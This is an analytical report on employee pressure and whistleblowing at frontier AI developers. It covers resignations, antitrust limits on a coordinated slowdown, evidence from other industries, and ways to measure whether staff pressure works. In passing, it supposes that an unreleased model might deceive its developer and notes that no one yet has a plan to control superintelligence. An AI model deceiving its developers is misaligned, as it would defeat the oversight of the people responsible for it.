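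Employees who stay with the intention of resigning later also find it hard to judge when to go, because conditions usually worsen a little at a time and each step looks tolerable beside the last. Safety teams set their thresholds before a test for much the same reason, and an employee could likewise write down in advance what would make them resign. Coxon told The New York Times that his own decision was mostly gradual and emotional, until "eventually it kind of snapped".

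Employees who leave and those who stay can also reinforce each other. Anthropic could have treated Coxon as one unhappy former employee if Hubinger and Marks had not spoken publicly. The two senior researchers, in turn, might never have stated their fears so bluntly in public without Coxon.

### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, or to encourage regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that Amodei's first essay, which appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, was criticized as an attempt to encourage such regulation.

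The charge of marketing fits executives better than it fits Coxon. He insisted that his posts were "not a marketing stunt", and said executives sounded more frightened in private than in public, where they softened their language. He also left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested. The New York Times' interviews support him on one point, because employees had been writing the same things in private chats, where they had no one to market to. Machine-learning researchers who answered an AI Impacts survey in 2022, before the boom in chatbots, typically gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster.

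An executive may sincerely believe a warning that also helps the company. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. What a company gives up after issuing a warning is a better test than motive. A delay that loses Anthropic six weeks of its lead is some evidence of sincerity. The leader gives up less under a law that binds every developer, though it may still be a good law.

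### Antitrust law and the case for stopping alone

Several signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted developers to agree among themselves on a slower pace. Executives told staff they would slow down if rivals did too. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact to delay new products could look like such an agreement, and the New York Times' sources said the companies feared this. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support.

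Good intentions might not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be the danger. Safety standards that leave companies free to compete are easier to defend. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei proposes that developers set such standards voluntarily while legislation is pending, with embedded evaluators checking compliance.

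Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by describing a planned agreement to the Department of Justice and asking whether it would sue. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also approve some voluntary agreements and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. Alternatively, Congress could impose the limit itself. Competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that restricts competition, so petitioning the federal government carries much less legal risk than a private agreement.

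According to Smartmania, Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, because any of them could stop on its own. Antitrust law forbids certain agreements, but it does not require a company to train its next model.

The companies answer that a developer that stops alone loses its lead and its influence while the others carry on. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. The reasoning holds only if winning the race is worth something. An executive who expects the winner to be able to control its AI has a reason to keep going, but one who agrees with Hubinger that nobody yet has a plan for controlling it has much less reason. A company gains nothing by building superintelligence before its rivals if it cannot control it.

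## How far the effect of staff pressure can be measured

In September 2026 some employees of AI companies urged their executives to pause development, and by the end of November Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model. Staff pressure may have led to the postponement, but the order of events fits several other explanations equally well.

### What it takes to show an effect

Showing that employees changed what a company did requires a dated demand, a later change that matches it, evidence linking the two, and an estimate of what the company would have done anyway. Public accounts often include the demand and the change, but rarely the evidence linking them and almost never the estimate.

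The date matters because companies often begin work on a change before outsiders hear of it, as OpenAI says it did with its revised reporting policy. The demand must also be specific enough for someone to check whether the company met it. A request to "take safety seriously" is too vague, because any company can claim to have done so.

The best evidence that staff pressure affected a decision is a record from the time, such as minutes in which an executive gives the staff's objection as a reason. A company's later explanation is weaker evidence, because the company chooses which reasons to publish. An unusual detail from the staff's demand that reappears in the company's own text is also evidence of influence. OpenAI's use of Jasmine Wang's term "pacing" suggests that she influenced its vocabulary, but it is poor evidence about how fast the company trains models.

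The measured effect of staff pressure depends heavily on how often companies would have made the same changes anyway. Suppose companies make a certain kind of change in 60% of cases without staff pressure and in 80% of cases with it. If pressure never stops a company from making a change it would otherwise have made, then (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or 25%, of the changes made under pressure would not have happened without it. Employees might count the other 75% as successes too, although those changes would have happened anyway. Nobody knows the real percentages for frontier developers.

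### Rival causes and missing cases

Many causes can act at once, as they did in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned, the press was covering his warning around the world, and the Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites nine people who said that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the break-in to discuss what to do. OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to look responsible and to keep releasing products.

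The executives' own views may also explain their decisions. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and Dario Amodei had called for regulation the year before he called for a slower pace. In other disputes, customers or governments also applied pressure. Users' reactions led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, and Canadian ministers demanded changes after the British Columbia shooting.

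Comparing companies can help separate these causes. Hardly anyone from xAI appears to have signed the July petition, yet Elon Musk, like Altman, endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within hours. So a chief executive could make that statement without much visible pressure from staff. The comparison is rough, because Musk had warned about AI for years and gave up nothing by endorsing an essay.

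The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Suppose half of all staff objections succeed, but outsiders hear of only one success in 50 and one failure in five. The success rate among publicly known cases would then be about 9%. Collections of whistleblowers' stories can be biased in the opposite direction. AIWI has documented six named cases and 16 anonymous reports. It says one insider's testimony shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, and that another's reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. Both claims may be right, but people who spoke up and achieved nothing are less likely to appear in such collections.

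In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin calls the record of pressure on AI companies "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort behind it. He offers two plausible reasons: many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and companies fear that disillusioned staff will leave. Judging that record would also require counting the failures and the changes the companies would have made anyway.

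### A scale of outcomes

People who disagree about whether staff pressure works often have different results in mind. Showing that it led an executive to make a promise takes very different evidence from showing that it prevented a disaster.

| Outcome | Evidence that it happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A dated speech, post or promise | The company does nothing more |
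| Written rule | The new text and the one it replaced | Leaders make exceptions or rewrite it |
| Resources | Staff, computing power or testing time that a team received | The team's results do not affect decisions |
| Changed release | A delay, withdrawal or altered model, and the original plan | A later model has the same fault |
| Reduced harm | Fewer or milder incidents than in a comparable case | The harm comes from another company's model |

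A company can stop at any of these steps. OpenAI, for example, promised computing power to its superalignment team but reportedly never delivered it. The steps can also come in a different order, as when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update before it changed its launch rules.

A dispute over a draft federal bill in the autumn of 2026 produced only a statement from Anthropic. Wiblin reports that the company had privately circulated the draft, under which only the Commerce Secretary could get the training of a dangerous model stopped, and only by going to a single court in Washington. The draft would also have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state law. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting. If the final text changes, outsiders will struggle to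 separate the employees' influence from that of the public critics.

A written rule is stronger evidence than a promise, but the executives who adopt a rule can usually repeal it. Google's 2018 ban on AI for weapons lasted less than seven years. By the time a company reconsiders a rule, many of the employees who demanded it may have left, and competitors may be doing what it forbids. It may also be years before keeping the rule would cost the company a lot of money. A fair assessment would therefore look at the rule again after that point, and count it as an effect of staff pressure only for as long as it constrained the company.

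To tell whether staff pressure changed a release, outsiders need to know the original plan, which Anthropic had not published for the model it postponed. It is even harder to show that the pressure reduced harm, and no public evidence shows this for any of the staff campaigns at frontier developers.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists and accounting researchers have studied whistleblowing in companies where the outcomes are easier to count. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from a provider of reporting systems. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

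*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the two professors' study, covering internal whistleblowing systems at more than 900 companies. Companies whose use of the systems was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely use varied between companies) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

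These are associations, so the reports may not have caused the difference. Companies that used the systems actively tended to be older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance used them less. Good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The paper notes that serious trouble would produce more reports and more lawsuits together. That makes the link between more reports and fewer lawsuits more impressive, but good management could still explain it.

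Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) came closer to isolating a cause by studying large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests many of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by their employee relations and internal controls.

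Another version of their paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. The estimate extrapolates from higher benefits to perfect protection, which no real law provides. It also measures complaints, which can increase without the employer becoming safer.

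*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who revealed each reported fraud case in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. A 2007 version, which covered companies with assets above $750 million, credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16%, auditors and the media with 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission with 6%. People whose job was to look for fraud found little more than a third of the cases, according to the NBER's digest of that version.

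The 19% is a share of exposed frauds. If two more frauds stayed hidden for every one exposed, employees revealed about 6% of the total. The study also cannot show how many of the frauds revealed by employees would have come out later if the employee had kept quiet.

A whistleblower law may also work by deterring misconduct, so there is less to report. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tested this for the rewards that the Securities and Exchange Commission began offering in 2011. The main difficulty, they explain, is that the provision reached all listed American companies at almost the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. They therefore used earlier state laws that rewarded people for exposing fraud at companies in which a state pension fund had invested. Companies already subject to those laws should have had less reason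 to change in 2011 than the rest.

In an earlier dissertation, Lee found that exposure to the same state laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. After the federal rewards began, the probability fell more among companies that had not been exposed to the state laws. Both findings are consistent with deterrence. However, Berger and Lee measured fraud with a score that predicts misstatements from a company's accounts, as Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* explains. Companies could lower their score by making their accounts look more ordinary without committing less fraud.

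Actual accusations also seem to deter misconduct. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde (2017) compared companies accused in whistleblower cases, obtained from the US government, with other companies. After being accused, companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively, and this lasted for at least two more years. Some may have improved because the authorities were watching them, regardless of who had reported them.

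#### Legal protection and workplace injuries

The study most relevant to AI safety, *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024), measured how workplace injuries changed after American courts barred employers from dismissing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Courts adopted this rule at different times in different states, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, so the researchers could compare the change in injuries in states that had just adopted it with the change elsewhere.

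In their 2022 working paper, Johnson and colleagues found that the court-made rule cut rates of workplace injury and illness by 11% to 13%. The reduction began within a year and lasted several years. Laws passed by state legislatures had weaker and less consistent effects, except where employers faced large penalties. The court-made rule let employees sue for punitive damages, which can be very large. It also reduced injuries much more in workplaces with unions, which tell workers about their rights and help them file claims.

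The study shows that protecting employees from retaliation can make workplaces safer. But the rule protected compensation claims as well as whistleblowing, so the study does not show how much of the fall came from warnings about danger.

### How well these results transfer to AI

The finding that people report more when retaliation costs them less probably holds for AI staff too, but the size of the effect may differ. American unemployment benefits are typically a few hundred dollars a week, which is trivial to a researcher with $2 million in equity. Protecting the equity would matter far more to that researcher, but no one has measured how much more often people speak up when their equity is safe.

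Johnson and colleagues' results raise doubts about California's SB 53. The law's fines do not apply to retaliation, so the threat to a company depends on what courts award employees who sue. The effect was stronger in unionised workplaces, and few researchers at frontier developers have a union, which is also a reason to watch the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

Measuring a reduction in harm from AI is much harder than counting injuries. A researcher comparing two groups of equal size needs roughly 1,000 accidents in one and 900 in the other to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% fall at the usual 5% significance level. American workplaces quickly have that many accidents, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges only about 80 incidents.

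An unprecedented catastrophe has no earlier cases to count. Suppose the yearly chance of one is 1%, and staff pressure halves it. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would then be 95% with the pressure and 90% without it. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the pressure had worked, even though halving the risk would be a major benefit.

The studies also rely on fines, violations, lawsuits or signs of fraud. A frontier developer can legally do something its safety staff consider reckless, so employees could prevent a disaster without changing any of those numbers. An inspector can check a complaint about a missing machine guard in an afternoon, but checking a warning that an unreleased model might deceive its developer requires access to the model, computing power and scarce experts, who may still disagree after months of work.

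There are also very few frontier developers, and new laws tend to apply to all of them from the same day, as SB 53 did. Berger and Lee faced the same problem, but here there is no obvious comparison group of companies already under a similar law. Researchers might instead compare one company's offices in London and California, where staff have different legal protection, but the samples would be small, and staff in different offices do different work.

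### Surveys of AI staff

No public survey reliably shows what share of employees at frontier developers know or trust their company's reporting channels. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports Movchan Agency's finding that 82% of AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Over half said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

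The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% includes people who said nothing about a colleague's exaggerated sales claim. Someone who stayed silent in a meeting may also have raised the matter privately afterwards. The percentage cannot be applied to the staff of frontier developers without a sample from those companies, because "AI workers" is a far wider group.

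In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, in what they believe is the largest survey of its kind. The survey covers attitudes to AI, and many AI researchers work at universities, so it cannot show whether company staff dare to act on their worries. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. Many recognised risks but lacked the authority or support to act on them. Interviews like these can explain why people stay silent, but they cannot show how many people do so.

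Many of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or trust the internal channels. According to its 2025 *Call on AI Companies*, every insider it had spoken to supported publishing the policies. This unanimity suggests that people who already shared AIWI's concerns were more willing to talk to it.

The most suitable survey is one AIWI designed with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what they know about raising concerns, what stops them from doing so, how their company evaluates concerns and which reporting channels exist. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through entry points it can verify, asks simple questions that only insiders could answer, and removes contradictory responses.

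Anonymity makes this checking difficult. Respondents need not name their employer, and a clever outsider might pass the check. The survey's page promises not to collect metadata but also describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey, which could put off a cautious employee. AIWI also says it will not compare or rank companies, so its published results may not show whether a better written policy, such as one with a high score from the Future of Life Institute, earns more trust.

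A low response rate could make even a well-designed survey almost useless for estimating how common a view is. If 300 of a company's 5,000 employees reply and 60% of them distrust the hotline, that is 180 people. The other 4,700 might all trust it or all distrust it, so the true share could be anywhere from 3.6% to 97.6%. Inviting a random sample and following up with people who don't reply would narrow that range far more than collecting another few hundred volunteers. Only the companies have complete staff lists, but they could let a university draw the sample and hold the answers itself.

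### Data that would allow a better test

Developers already hold, or could easily keep, most of the records a better test would need.

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns, the action taken and the time to resolve them | Whether internal reports change anything | Fewer reports may mean fewer problems or more fear |
| Days that testers had with the final version before each release | Whether complaints about rushed tests led to longer ones | Automation changes how much testers can do in a day |
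| Written dissent before each launch | How often leaders overrule staff, and with what result | Staff may stop writing dissents if they expect punishment |
| Papers submitted, edited, delayed and refused, with reasons | Whether the company holds back unwelcome findings | Researchers may not submit papers they expect it to refuse |

A count of the concerns employees raise should be paired with another measure, such as a survey of trust, because a company could otherwise improve its figures by frightening people out of reporting. Employees also cannot use a channel they have not heard of, and Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' programmes or doubt that the regulator will investigate. An increase in reports after a publicity campaign could therefore mean only that more people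 know where to report.

A record of dissent would be especially useful because it captures the date and content of a demand before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose staff objected to ten of a company's 50 launches, and four of those ten models (40%) later showed serious faults, compared with four of the other 40 (10%). That difference would suggest that executives should listen to objections. But if they did listen and fixed the faults before launch, the difference would disappear, and the dissent might wrongly look worthless. The record would therefore also need to include what the company changed in response.

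Confidentiality is a weaker obstacle than companies may claim. Stubben and Welch did their research without names or the text of individual reports. At a small developer, a count alone might identify someone, so companies could publish figures late, in ranges or combined with those of their competitors. An evaluator working inside a company, as METR does at Anthropic, could check the totals. The information that California's attorney general must publish each year will not cover ordinary objections that staff raise in meetings.

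Employees could collect some of the evidence themselves. An organisation such as the staff coalition could deposit dated, specific requests with a university, which would pair each one with a similar request that only outsiders had made. A year later, someone with no stake in the result could check which requests the companies had met. If companies met 16 of 40 staff requests and 10 of 40 outside ones, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. The university would need about 150 requests in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.
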